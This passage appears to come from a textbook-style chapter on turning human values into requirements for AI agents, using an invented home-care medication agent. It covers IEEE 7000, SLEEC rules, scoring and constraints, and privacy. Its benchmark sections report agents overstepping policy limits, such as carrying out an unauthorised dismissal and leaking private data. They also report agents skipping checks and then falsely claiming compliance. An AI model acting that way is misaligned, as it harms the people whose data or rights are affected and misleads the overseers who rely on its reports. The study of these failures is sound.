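Writing the test can also change the design. Some of the staged doses should happen while the home's internet connection is down. An agent in the home cannot send an alert then, so the company's server has to detect the lost connection and send the alert itself. A team that had written only "the agent alerts the daughter" might have missed this.

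In *Governance by Glass-Box*, the lowest-level requirements concern only the system's inputs and outputs. This suits agents that run on language models, because testers can check what an agent does without understanding how the model works inside. The privacy requirement in the table is limited to inputs and outputs in this way, but the safety requirement also depends on the daughter or the nurse answering the phone.

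The owner needs the authority to change the feature and must be accountable for the result. Without an owner, several people could again make decisions that are each defensible but together lead to a missed dose.

### Asking what a requirement is for

A worse requirement for the same agent, also with invented figures, is "The client confirms 95% of reminders within ten minutes." It has an indicator and a threshold, and the agent's log would supply the data without extra work. A manager might well prefer it to the safety requirement in the table.

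Asking the upward question shows a problem with the 95% target. Confirming reminders is supposed to improve safety, but pressing a button is not a means of taking a pill. At most, it helps indirectly, because other people can tell from a missing confirmation that the client may need help. That works only if the confirmations are true. The easiest way for engineers to reach 95% would be to repeat the reminder, louder each time, until the client pressed the button. A client who pressed it just to stop the noise would raise the confirmation rate but be less safe, because she would also cancel the alert that could have brought help.

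The requirement also describes the client's behaviour, when it should describe the system's. If a team asked why they had the requirement, they might find that it was mostly there because the company wanted to show that people use the product.

The safety requirement in the table avoids the worst of this by measuring what happens when no confirmation arrives, but it still misses false confirmations. The nurse could catch some of them by counting the remaining pills at each visit. Once the agent was in use, the team would also have to keep checking whether the indicator still tracked safety.

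### What IEEE 7000 adds

A company with many products needs a more systematic procedure than one team's table. The engineering association IEEE publishes a standard, IEEE 7000-2021, for addressing ethical concerns during system design. According to Technology and Society, the standard's working group answered more than a thousand comments over three ballots before the seventh draft was approved in June 2021. The International Organization for Standardization adopted the standard in 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000.

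The standard has four main processes. First, the team describes what the system will do, in what context and with which outside partners. If the home-care agent uses another company's language model, the team should find out at this stage whether that company keeps the conversations.

Next, the team elicits and ranks values. In value-based engineering, the method built around the standard, the team does this with the three moral theories that Bednar and Spiekermann tested on their students. The team groups the harms and benefits it finds by the value they concern, then decides which groups have priority.

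The third process turns the highest-ranked values into ethical value requirements, which may be technical or organisational. Examples could be "the daughter does not learn who visited unless her mother consents" and "a nurse is always on call to answer alerts".

In the last step, risk-based design, the team asks what could stop the system from meeting each ethical value requirement and derives detailed system requirements from the answers. A threat analysis is enough for low-risk systems, but high-risk ones need a fuller impact assessment. In the home-care example, the agent might give in to a leading question, so the team needs to test its replies. The daughter might also log in as her mother, so the system needs a separate way of signing in.

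The team keeps records throughout, including a description of the system and its context, a register of the values and their priorities, the ethical value requirements, and the design decisions that treat each risk. IEEE emphasises traceability, so that a reader can follow a value from the first description of the system through to its design. If the client later tells the agent that her daughter may know about her new friend, the team can find every requirement that assumed otherwise.

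Under value-based engineering, an organisation should also be willing to give up an investment if it cannot resolve the ethical concerns. This partly answers the question about the battery cage, which the values hierarchy does not address.

However, according to its abstract, the standard gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply values such as fairness and privacy (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022). A team could follow every process and still set a threshold that protects nobody. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, report that various case studies have tested the approach, but it is based on Spiekermann's own earlier work, so independent trials would be more persuasive.

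### Requirements that come from law

Some requirements apply whatever the stakeholders say. Under Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data must build data protection into the system, both when it chooses the means of processing and during the processing itself. By default, the system may process only the data needed for each purpose. This limits how much data the organisation collects, what it does with them, how long it keeps them and who can see them.

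For the home-care agent, this counts against showing the daughter a full record of visits by default, unless the company can explain why she needs every detail. The GDPR's exemption for purely personal or household activities may well cover the daughter, but it does not cover the company. The regulation also lets organisations take cost, risk and the state of the art into account, so the company still has to set its own thresholds.

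Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. An agent that only gives reminders and books visits may not count as high-risk, but it probably would if its maker sold it as a medical device that needed outside assessment.

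These duties do not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. A team that starts work now on an agent it expects to sell in 2028 should plan for oversight from the beginning, because adding it later could mean rebuilding how the agent acts.

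Aizenberg and van den Hoven note that designing with stakeholders for the values behind human rights can lead to requirements beyond the minimum set by current law. Meeting a legal requirement can also achieve little. Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues argue in *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems* that ordinary users usually lack the information, authority and context to oversee an algorithm's decisions. The client, for example, could have a stop button without knowing when to press it. If people can only choose among suggestions that the system has already selected, they may have little real control.

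### Does value sensitive design stop too early?

In the same 2026 paper, Herrmann and colleagues argue more broadly that VSD elicits values well but "lacks concrete mechanisms to operationalize values as system properties", so the values remain largely qualitative. They add that it gives little help with trade-offs between groups of unequal power, and few ways for stakeholders to revise values after a system goes into use.

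They propose five requirements for designing what they call value-critical systems, in which alignment with stakeholders' values is central to design, operation and acceptance:

1. Capture the diversity of values across cultures, organisations and individuals.
2. Represent values explicitly, and make them traceable to design decisions and outcomes.
3. Support negotiation over trade-offs, and document the compromises.
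4. Evaluate the system by how it realises values in its behaviour, using both metrics and the views of the people affected.
5. Keep adapting the system as values change.

The first criticism has some support from practice, since Harbers and Neerincx had the same difficulty in their work for the train controllers. But Herrmann and colleagues don't discuss the values hierarchy, which Van de Poel published in 2013, or IEEE 7000, both of which address the gap they describe. Their criticism is fair to VSD as Friedman and her collaborators first set it out, but less so to the wider family of methods now available.

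They also attribute the lack of formal mechanisms to the fact that values depend on context, which no method can change. A mechanism that turned "privacy" into the same requirement everywhere would get it wrong in many places, which is why Van de Poel refuses to treat specification as deduction. Their own five requirements are fairly abstract, and they leave applying them to actual systems for future work. A home-care company that adopted all five would still have to decide how late a dose may be.

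The second requirement, for traceable values, has the most developed proposals. Wohlrab, Herrmann and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting value-aware software engineering through traceability and value tactics*, suggest a catalogue of "value tactics", which are general, reusable design decisions that support a value. They borrow the idea from software architecture, where engineers can improve reliability with a known tactic such as a "heartbeat", a regular signal that a device is still running. The daily message telling the daughter that the reminders are working is also a heartbeat, and it supports both her peace of mind and her mother's safety.

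Under their scheme, a team breaks values into subvalues, ranks them with stakeholders, chooses tactics, and derives requirements, recording the link at each step. Developers and testers who never met the stakeholders can then see why a requirement exists. For privacy, one tactic is to keep user information private by default. Other links are less obvious. For honesty, one tactic in the catalogue is to make transactions anonymous, on the grounds that people will share their opinions if they don't have to fear the consequences. Anonymity can also make lying easier, so a developer would need that explanation along with the link. Wohlrab and colleagues present their work as a vision, illustrate it with an imaginary chat app, and leave its effect on real software projects as a question for future research.

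*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) represents each value as a "normative goal" with a fixed set of fields. These include the goal's source (such as a law or standard), the principle it serves, a more concrete proxy for that principle, and the condition under which the goal applies. Software then translates the goals into rules that it can check for conflicts.

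Their example is a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. One goal serves autonomy, with consent as the proxy, and its plain-language definition is to restrict monitoring to the vital signs that the patient has authorised. The formal version reads:

∀ *s* ∈ Sensors: (ConsentStatus = Full ∧ *s* ∉ AuthorizedSensors) ⇒ ¬Monitor(*s*)

The formula means that if the patient has consented to full monitoring but has not authorised a particular sensor, the system does not monitor with that sensor. It therefore places no limit on monitoring when the patient has given only partial consent, which is when a limit matters most. Other parts of the model deal with partial consent, so the whole system may still behave properly, but this formula does not mean the same as the sentence it is supposed to express. Removing the condition about full consent would fix the formula. A reviewer can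 spot the mismatch because the record keeps the principle, the sentence and the formula together.

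## Writing value requirements in a form an agent can follow

A tester can check whether the home-care agent alerts someone about a missed dose, but the agent also needs that requirement in a form that guides its actions. Designers' four main options are to write rules with exceptions, score outcomes with numbers, set limits for an optimiser, or give a language model instructions in ordinary language.

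| Form | What it expresses well | What it guarantees | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rules with exceptions** | Duties, bans and deadlines in situations people foresaw | Software can check every behaviour of a design model against the rules | Nobody foresaw the situation, or a sensor reading is wrong |
| **Numerical value functions** | Degrees of better and worse, including for options nobody listed | A ranking of the options, if the scores and the simulation are right | The score leaves out something people care about |
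| **Constraints on an optimiser** | Limits that no amount of benefit may override | Average harm stays below the limit, if the estimate of harm is right | The average hides who suffers the harm, or no option meets the limit |
| **Natural-language instructions** | Almost anything, including tone and judgment | Nothing by themselves | The model overlooks, forgets or overrides an instruction |

### Rules with exceptions

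SLEEC rules are a well-developed example of the first form. They are meant to capture social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) developed the rule language with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, and describe it in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*.

One test case is a robot that helps a physically impaired person living at home to get dressed. It can also open the curtains and call for support. When the user asks it to open the curtains, the robot must do so within 60 seconds. If the user is not fully dressed, it must instead refuse within 30 seconds. But if the user is also very distressed, it must open them anyway.

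This rule has a trigger (the request), a response, a time limit and two defeaters, which are conditions that cancel a rule or replace it with another. In the SLEEC language, each defeater begins with "unless", and if several apply, the last of them takes precedence. A rule can also attach a condition to its trigger and include a fallback in case the agent misses the deadline. Triggers and responses are events, while conditions and defeaters depend on measures, which are readings the agent can look up at any time, such as the room temperature or the user's level of distress.

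When people from several professions write rules for the same agent, the rules can easily contradict one another. To find contradictions, software translates each rule into a precise description of every sequence of events the rule allows, with a tick for each unit of time. It then combines two rules and searches for a point where together they allow nothing more to happen, or allow only time to pass.

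Getir Yaman and colleagues show how this works with a firefighting drone. One rule requires the drone to go home within a minute of its battery becoming critical if the air is cooler than 25°C. Another forbids it to go home for five minutes after it sounds its alarm. The software found that these rules conflict if the alarm sounds 13 seconds after the battery becomes critical, because the drone must then go home within 47 seconds while the second rule still forbids it.

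The same descriptions show when a rule is redundant because another rule already excludes everything it excludes. They also let engineers verify a design by supplying a model of the agent's control software. Verification software then checks that the rule allows every sequence of events the model can produce. If the rule excludes one, the engineers get that sequence as a counterexample.

For the dressing robot, five experts in fields including law, ethics and psychology wrote 14 rules, and the researchers added seven. The software found three conflicts and six redundancies, all of which the experts accepted as real. The conflicts mostly arose because different experts had written the same rule using different names for the robot's abilities. After revision, 16 rules remained. The researchers had encouraged the experts to imagine extra abilities, so only five rules concerned things the modelled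 robot could do, and the design broke one of those five.

That rule gives the user two minutes to agree to another attempt after dressing is abandoned before the robot calls for support. But the engineer had also followed a requirement to call support within one minute of a fall. If the user fell and the robot then abandoned dressing, it could not follow both rules. An expert agreed that one minute was too strict, so the researchers concluded that the design should relax that deadline. This removes the conflict, but it could delay help for someone who has fallen while the robot waits for an answer about putting on a coat. Exempting falls from the two-minute wait would probably have been better. The software can detect that two requirements are incompatible, but people still have to decide which one to change.

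The experts found the language intuitive but ran into three restrictions. They had to replace phrases such as "in a few minutes" with exact times, could not require two actions in one response, and could not ban an action permanently, because every ban needs a time limit.

### A missed dose and an objection

Suppose the nurse wants to hear about a missed dose within 30 minutes, and the client wants the agent to tell no one if she objects. As before, a dose counts as missed when it is two hours late. These rules and figures are invented.

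```
R1  when DoseMissed then TellNurse within 30 minutes
R2  when DoseMissed and clientObjects then not TellNurse within 12 hours
R3  when DoseMissed and clientObjects then not TellDaughter within 12 hours
```

"Tell no one" needs two rules because each response can contain only one action. The bans have to end at some point, so each lasts 12 hours.

R1 and R2 clash. If the client misses a dose and objects, then after 30 minutes R1 requires the agent to have told the nurse, while R2 forbids it. The simplest repair is to add "unless clientObjects" to R1. But the client might object to an alert about a vitamin pill or about a heart drug, and the nurse would probably accept silence only about the vitamin. A narrower repair uses two defeaters:

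```
R1  when DoseMissed then TellNurse within 30 minutes
      unless clientObjects then not TellNurse within 12 hours
      unless doseCritical or (not clientResponsive)
        then TellNurse within 30 minutes
```

The team must also delete R2, because it would still forbid the message that the last line requires. R3 can stay, so the daughter gets no message even when the nurse gets one. People have to decide whether a critical medicine should outweigh the client's refusal, and the rule only records their decision.

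The condition about responsiveness avoids a mistake described in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's example, a home robot calls emergency support when it finds someone on the floor. An exception to this rule, called a defeater, prohibited the call for four minutes if the person did not assent. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the exception delayed help for the people who needed it most.

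A second tool detected the problem by checking the whole set of rules against the robot's purpose. Comparing rules in pairs would have missed it, because no two rules contradicted each other. The researchers limited the prohibition to people who are responsive, which meant giving the robot a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

The same defeater also conflicted with a rule to call support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Calinescu and colleagues resolved the conflict by shortening the prohibition from four minutes to one, so that it always ends before the smoke deadline. But the robot now has to respect a conscious person's refusal for only a minute, even when there is no fire. An exception for smoke alarms would have fixed this without weakening the refusal.

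Rules can also be compatible in some situations but impossible to follow together in others. *SLEECinFRET* (Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard, 2026) gives the example of a nursing-home robot that must keep the window closed in freezing weather. It must also open the window when a resident asks, unless the resident is undressed. The robot can obey both rules on a warm day, but not when a dressed resident asks on a freezing day. The paper's tool checks whether some design could satisfy the rules for every combination of inputs. It generated 13 test cases for the repaired window rules, but it cannot yet check for redundancy or express fallbacks.

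Under the repaired home-care rule, the agent reads the measures at the moment the dose counts as missed, so an objection ten minutes later has no effect, even if the agent has not yet told the nurse. To handle later objections, the team would need another rule, triggered by the objection itself.

Long time limits also make checking slow. Getir Yaman and colleagues checked their 21 dressing rules in under 40 minutes, but when they made every deadline eight times longer, the redundancy check did not finish within six hours. They suggest counting time in the largest unit that divides all the deadlines exactly, which their tool does not yet do. With a unit of 30 minutes, the 12-hour ban would take 24 ticks instead of 43,200 one-second ticks.

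### Scoring the states a norm leads to

A rule treats behaviour as either allowed or forbidden. A numerical approach measures how much better or worse things become when a norm is in force. Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, represent a value as a person's preferences between states of the world. For a value *v*, Prf*ᵥ*(*s*, *s′*) is a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how much the person prefers state *s′* to state *s*. A norm *n* changes which states can follow one another. Its alignment with the value is the average preference over every step of every path that the norm allows:

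Algn(*n*, *v*) = (sum of Prf*ᵥ*(*s*, *s′*) over all steps *s* → *s′* on all paths) / (total number of steps)

A positive result means the norm tends to lead to states the person prefers. The definition treats all steps as equally likely, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic.

Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, score only the state in which a path ends. A function *f*ᵥ gives each state a score from −1, if it strongly opposes the value, to 1, if it strongly promotes it. The alignment of a set of norms *N* is the expected score of the final state, which they estimate by simulating many paths:

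Algn(*N*, *v*) = E[*f*ᵥ(final state of a path under *N*)]

These definitions are more similar than they look. If a person's preference between two states is the difference between the states' scores, the intermediate scores cancel out, and for paths of equal length only the first and last states matter. Either definition can give a good score to a month in which the client is miserable for three weeks and content on the last day. Montes and Sierra mention scoring every state along the path as an alternative, which would suit home care better.

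The following invented simulation compares two norms over 1,000 days. The client takes her medicine on 900 days. On 80 days she misses a dose and does not object to an alert, and on the other 20 she misses a dose and objects. The safety score is 1 for a day with no missed dose, 0.5 if the nurse knows about a missed dose, and −1 if nobody knows. The privacy score is −1 if the agent tells the nurse against the client's wishes, and 1 otherwise.

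| Norm | Safety | Privacy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always tell the nurse | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.955 |
| Tell the nurse unless the client objects | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.960 |

With equal weights, the exception scores highest by a small margin. If privacy has less than three-sevenths of the total weight, always telling the nurse scores highest. Under the definition, the designer chooses the weights, and Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that their approach ultimately requires measuring different values on a common scale.

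A score can also represent a value badly. Montes and Sierra simulated a society of 200 agents, ten of whom tried to evade taxes, and searched for the tax rules that best served fairness and those that best served equality. They defined fairness as evaders ending up in the poorest fifth of the population. The best rules for fairness scored 0.93 out of 1. They taxed the richer groups heavily, because undetected evaders tended to be there, and gave most of the money to the middle. They didn't rely on catching or fining more evaders than the rules for equality did. Honest agents in the richer groups also paid the heavy taxes, since the definition of fairness didn't include harm to them. The best rules for equality scored 0.95 and left most of the evaders among the richest agents.

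Sierra and colleagues found that the definition of a value can also change which norm ranks best. They compared three tax rules in a simple two-player game, using four definitions of equality. When equality meant only that the players' gains should be similar, a tax that rose with income usually ranked first. Under definitions that gave more weight to a player's own gain, it often had no advantage or did worse.

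Instead of running a simulation, someone can state directly how far each norm promotes or demotes each value. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* calls such a statement a norm promotion function, and notes that researchers often use these functions without formalising them properly. Montes and Sierra object that these functions assume the answer without justifying it. The criticism is fair, but a simulation of the client's household would also depend on guesses about how often she objects and why. An expert's direct judgment may be no worse, and it is easier for others to question.

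### Setting a limit instead of a price

A weighted score allows a large enough gain in privacy to make up for any loss of safety. Designers who find this unacceptable can set a limit on harm. The two approaches can be written as:

- **Weighted:** maximise E[benefit] − *λ* · E[harm]
- **Constrained:** maximise E[benefit] subject to E[harm] ≤ *d*

The weighted objective requires the designer to choose how heavily to penalize harm, *λ*, before finding out how much harm results. If the designer instead sets a limit on harm, *d*, they can use the constrained objective to find out how much benefit is possible within it.

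In the invented simulation, the exception leaves 2% of days with a missed dose that nobody knows about. If the limit is 1%, the agent cannot use the exception, even though equal weights favoured it. The repaired version of R1, under which the agent tells the nurse about missed critical doses despite an objection, would meet the limit if at least half of those missed doses were critical. A better limit might count only critical doses, because missing a vitamin pill does little harm.

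A limit on expected harm is a limit on an average, so a company with 100 clients could meet the 1% limit even if one client missed a dose every day and nobody noticed. The company would therefore also need a limit for each client. Sometimes no option meets the limit, and the team has to change either the design or the limit. This is inconvenient, but it forces the team to decide on a tradeoff that would have gone unnoticed in a weighted score.

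Designers can also combine scores with limits. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017) does this to choose a set of norms. It adds up the values that the norms support, giving preferred values more weight, and looks for a set with a high total whose cost stays within a fixed budget. A home-care company could set a limit on harm in the same way.

### Instructions in ordinary language

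Agents that run on language models can take requirements as plain text. A company can tell the agent to be tactful about missed doses, which would be very hard to write as a SLEEC rule or a score. It can also give the agent the same handbook its staff use. However, the agent may not follow these instructions.

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 65 office tasks in simulated companies, each governed by a policy document of 20 to 124 pages. The tasks averaged about 30 tool calls. An agent passed only if it did everything the policy required and nothing it prohibited. In July 2026, the best of 30 model configurations passed 36.2% of trials, and most of the leading ones passed fewer than 25%.

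The low scores are partly due to strict grading. Each task had about 13 criteria, so an agent that met each one independently 92% of the time would pass only about 34% of tasks. When the researchers allowed one missed criterion, the leading models' scores roughly doubled. The best score had risen by 14 points since June, and developers have released stronger models since July, so current scores are probably higher. But even 92% per criterion is far below the more than 99% reliability specified in the invented safety requirement.

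How the agents failed is more worrying than their scores. In one task, the policy allowed only two named people to authorise a dismissal, but a vice-president who was not one of them ordered one by email. In one trial, the agent searched for authorisation from either of the two, found none, and carried out the dismissal anyway. Nobody was trying to trick it. The home-care agent could easily get a similar request from the daughter, such as "I'm worried, please just tell me who is there."

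Other agents ran a required check and then ignored the result, or skipped the check and acted as if it had succeeded. In nearly every failed trial, the agent ended by confidently reporting that it had followed the policy. A company therefore cannot rely on an agent's own report of whether it respected a client's wishes.

Agents can also reach the right result in the wrong way. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and healthcare. The agents achieved the right outcome in 69.3% of runs, but did so while following the required process in only 13.8%. For example, an agent might file a bank dispute correctly but fail to tell the customer that the bank also needs written confirmation. The exact figure depends on how the researchers wrote and graded the requirements, because another language model judged some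 of the process requirements and missing any one requirement counted as failing the run. Still, a company that checked only whether the nurse received her alert would not notice if the agent had also told the daughter.

Agents also lose track of instructions during long conversations. In a case from *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), GPT-5.4 was told never to recommend a product costing more than $50, and eight turns later it recommended $349 headphones. Agents may be especially likely to break prohibitions. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026), three of the four models with detailed data kept producing required text but increasingly broke prohibitions. All the rules concerned formatting, but if the same thing happens with privacy rules, a prohibition such as "tell no one" would fail sooner than a requirement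 such as "tell the nurse".

Improving the system around a model helps it follow a policy. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) added a second agent that checks the main agent's conduct against the policy and explains how to correct it. For three models handling airline customers, this raised the share of tasks completed correctly in all four trials by 6 to 12 percentage points. *Beyond IVR* (2026) reports that taking an agent through a support policy in a more structured way allowed the small model GPT-4o-mini to follow it better than the larger GPT-4o. However, a checker that is itself a language model can make the same kinds of mistakes as the agent it checks.

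### Why a proof does not carry over

When engineers verify a design against SLEEC rules, their proof covers every behaviour of a model of that design. Calinescu and colleagues point out that existing tools can translate a verified model into working code. Engineers can then use the proof to draw conclusions about the real robot, as long as the translation is correct and the sensors are accurate.

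A language-model agent's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers and the text it has just processed, not on such a model, and nobody has a diagram that covers everything it might do. A team could draw a diagram of how the home-care agent should behave and prove that the diagram satisfies R1, but the agent could still break R1. Adding the rule to the agent's instructions would not help much, because the rule would then be part of the input text, which the model may fail to follow.

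The team can recover part of the guarantee by placing a guard between the agent and its tools. A guard is an ordinary program that inspects each action before it takes effect. It is small enough to verify, and the agent cannot send a message without going through it. Panavas and colleagues recommend hard controls of this kind for now. Calinescu and colleagues propose using SLEEC rules as guards while the agent runs, partly because the team can then update the rules without fully retraining the agent.

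Bans are easier to enforce this way than duties. A guard can block a message to the daughter, but it cannot make the agent tell the nurse. So the team needs a separate timer that sends a standard alert if the agent has not sent one within 25 minutes (an invented figure).

A guard also enforces only what its rules cover. In CXBench's default mode, software submits a customer's request only after the customer has confirmed the details, so the agent cannot skip that step, but it can still leave out a required notice or make a promise the company cannot keep. A guard that checks only who receives a message will miss what the message reveals, so the team also needs rules about what information may go where.

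Finally, the guard depends on its measures being set correctly. If the client says "Oh, don't bother her with that," someone or something has to decide whether `clientObjects` is now true. If a language model decides, the proof about R1 holds only when the model interprets the client correctly. It would be safer for the agent to ask, "Shall I keep this from the nurse?" and for ordinary software to record which button the client presses in reply.

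## Designing and measuring for privacy

A guard between the agent and its tools needs rules about what information may go where, and Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a way to write them. Its basic idea is that information should follow the norms of its context. *Position* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025) adds three other claims from the theory. The first is that stopping a flow of information does not automatically protect privacy. The second is that a full description of a flow has five parts. The third is that when a new technology breaks an existing norm, people should examine whether the new flow is legitimate before they accept or condemn it.

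### Describing each flow

The five parts are the subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes, such as "in confidence" or "with consent". When a patient describes her symptoms to a doctor at a check-up, she is both the subject and the sender. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu stress that leaving out any part makes the verdict inconclusive. For example, nobody can judge "the agent shares visit data with the daughter" without knowing whose visits they are, which data the agent shares and on what condition.

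The table describes four invented flows for the home-care agent, which is the sender in each.

| Subject | Recipient | Type of information | Transmission principle | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Nurse | A missed dose of a critical medicine | The nurse needs it to care for the client | Yes |
| Client | Daughter | That someone visited | The client has switched on updates | Yes |
| Client and her friend | Daughter | The friend's name | The daughter asks, and the client has not agreed | No |
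| Nurse | Nurse's employer | Arrival and departure times | The employer wants to compare how fast nurses work | No |

Changing one part can reverse whether the agent may share something. The agent may name the friend if the client agrees, although the information is also about the friend, who might have asked the client to keep the visit quiet. It may give the nurse's arrival time to the daughter, who wants to know that somebody came. A simple label such as "visit times: confidential" could not express either distinction.

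Recipients also infer things they were never told. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) found that agents broke privacy norms in three main ways. They sent more detail than the task required, used a channel that reached too many people (such as a calendar description), or gave a recipient enough context to deduce the rest. In one case, a meeting agenda that mentioned "remediation actions" revealed a confidential audit to the manager under review. The designer therefore has to consider what each recipient already knows. For example, a recipient who knows that the same friend visits every Thursday can tell who is meant by "your mother had company on Thursday".

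### From collecting less to asking for consent

The surest way to prevent a bad flow of information is never to hold the information. Data minimisation, the principle that a system should use only the data its task requires, can guide even small choices about what to ask. For example, the home-care agent can ask the client whether she had company without asking who came.

Agents can learn sensitive information from ordinary requests, so leaving out obviously sensitive questions is not enough. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 30 experts discussed this problem. An agent that often reads messages aloud for someone can infer that the person has poor eyesight, and one that schedules pet-care deliveries can reveal when a home is empty.

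The agent does need some sensitive information, but it doesn't need all of it in one place. *Regulating AI Agents*, a 2026 paper on the law of agents, warns that an assistant with broad access may carry information into a context where it is inappropriate. Pesare and colleagues propose an architecture called federated silos to prevent this. Each domain, such as health or finance, has its own agent, and only that agent can read the domain's records. A coordinator handles requests without reading or storing the records. Their example concerns a patient with high blood pressure:

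1. The patient asks for help choosing a treatment.
2. The coordinator recognises a medical question and sends it only to the medical agent.
3. The medical agent reads her history, current medicines and test results, and may use outside tools, such as a model that recommends treatments. It cannot see her debts or legal disputes.
4. Before releasing anything, the medical agent removes unnecessary precision, for instance by replacing a number with a range.
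5. The coordinator receives the recommendation and passes it to the patient.

The domain agents never exchange messages. If the patient also wants a treatment she can afford, the coordinator queries the medical and financial agents separately. It is less clear whether the coordinator then merges their answers. The general design has it combine whatever the task requires, but in the worked example it presents the two answers without merging them. Merging gives the coordinator information about both her health and her money, but without it the patient has to match treatments to her budget herself.

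Pesare and colleagues argue from scenarios and report no measurements, so it is unknown how often such a system would leak private information or how many tasks it would fail. They also describe a pattern for fairness, in which specialised guard agents check a plan for particular kinds of bias before the system acts on it. In their pattern for pluralism, agents with different viewpoints debate without a coordinator and pass any remaining disagreement to the user.

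The architecture would still suit the home-care agent well. The component that records visits could send the component that writes to the daughter only the fact that someone came. The second component would then have no name to reveal, however cleverly the daughter asked. This would protect the name much better than an instruction to keep it secret. The daughter could still draw conclusions from extra nursing visits, because she has to know when the nurse is coming.

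Making a value coarser before it leaves a component can also reveal information. Staab and colleagues recommend omitting information first, then generalising it, then masking it, and asking for consent last. They prefer omission whenever a vaguer or masked version would itself reveal something. For example, a hospital that is owed money can check even a vague phrase like "medical hardship" against clinical records. The label "visitor: name hidden" would reveal to the daughter that her mother has something to hide, while "your mother had company" would not.

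Memory makes privacy harder to protect, because an agent can combine old details in ways nobody foresaw when it collected them. Mireshghallah (2025) reports in *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?* that leakage rose from zero to 20% over 50 queries when models could draw on a persistent store of data. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the exact figure is dated.

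A designer can limit how long an agent keeps data by giving each kind of record an expiry date. The home-care agent might keep individual dose times for two weeks (an invented figure) so that the nurse can compare them with the remaining pills. After that, it would keep only weekly totals. Some records have to last longer because investigators need them after an accident. Jenkins and colleagues point out that such logs can become a form of surveillance. They suggest restricting access by role and setting different retention rules for routine data and for evidence.

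Consent is useful when the person understands the choice and can still affect what happens. Agents often act too quickly for that. In an example from Jenkins and colleagues, an agent gives a user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table, and moves on to another, but the first restaurant still has the address. Withdrawing consent halfway through a task may not help if another agent continues as though the user still agreed.

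Asking about every step would exhaust people, as cookie notices did. Jenkins and colleagues suggest fixed checks for sensitive decisions, possibly with proof of identity, and otherwise asking only when the agent departs from what the user expects. They leave open how large a departure should prompt a question. For the home-care agent, the client could decide once whether her daughter is told about visitors, and the agent could ask again if her daughter asks for a visitor's name. It should ask on the client's own screen, because if it asked aloud while the daughter was in the room, she would hear what the client might want to keep private.

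### Testing agents for leaks

Early tests mostly had language models judge whether a disclosure was appropriate. PrivacyLens, a 2024 benchmark, also tested how the models acted. However, Staab and colleagues note that it supplied the whole context in advance and evaluated a single final action. Newer tests give agents working tools and let them find the private information themselves.

El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, also measured leaks inside the system. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario had 29 private fields, and the task needed three of them. One agent coordinated the work and delegated part of it to another. The researchers counted a leak whenever a field appeared somewhere the task did not require it. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced 4,979 usable runs.

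When several agents divided the work, private data leaked into the final output in 27.2% of runs, into messages between agents in 68.8%, and into shared memory in 46.7%. When a single agent did the same tasks, its final output leaked private data in 43.2% of runs. Dividing the work therefore reduced leaks in the final output but increased them inside the system. In one healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent, then returned an appointment confirmation that leaked no private data.

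In 41.7% of all runs, information leaked inside the system but not in the final output. Since 68.9% of runs leaked somewhere, a check on outputs alone would miss about 60% of the leaking runs. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe the share of missed violations as 41.7%, but that is the share of all runs. The rates also depend heavily on the choice of scenarios. Half the scenarios included an attack, which made little difference overall, yet a smaller test without attacks found leaks between agents in only 28% to 35% of runs.

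El Yagoubi and colleagues mainly measure unnecessary sharing, which makes a later breach more likely. They do not claim that every internal leak is a breach, and a message between two components may never reach a person. But if the home-care company's engineers can read these messages, they can also see any diagnosis in them.

More recent models still leak private information. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, on 936 tasks across 11 applications such as email, calendars and WhatsApp. In one task, a recruiter asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to write an update to a hiring manager, and the agent included a sensitive background check. The agents completed 94% to 99% of tasks, but the share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5%, for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, to 94.4%, for Gemini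 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. The software also affected the leak rate, since Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in a different program, OpenClaw.

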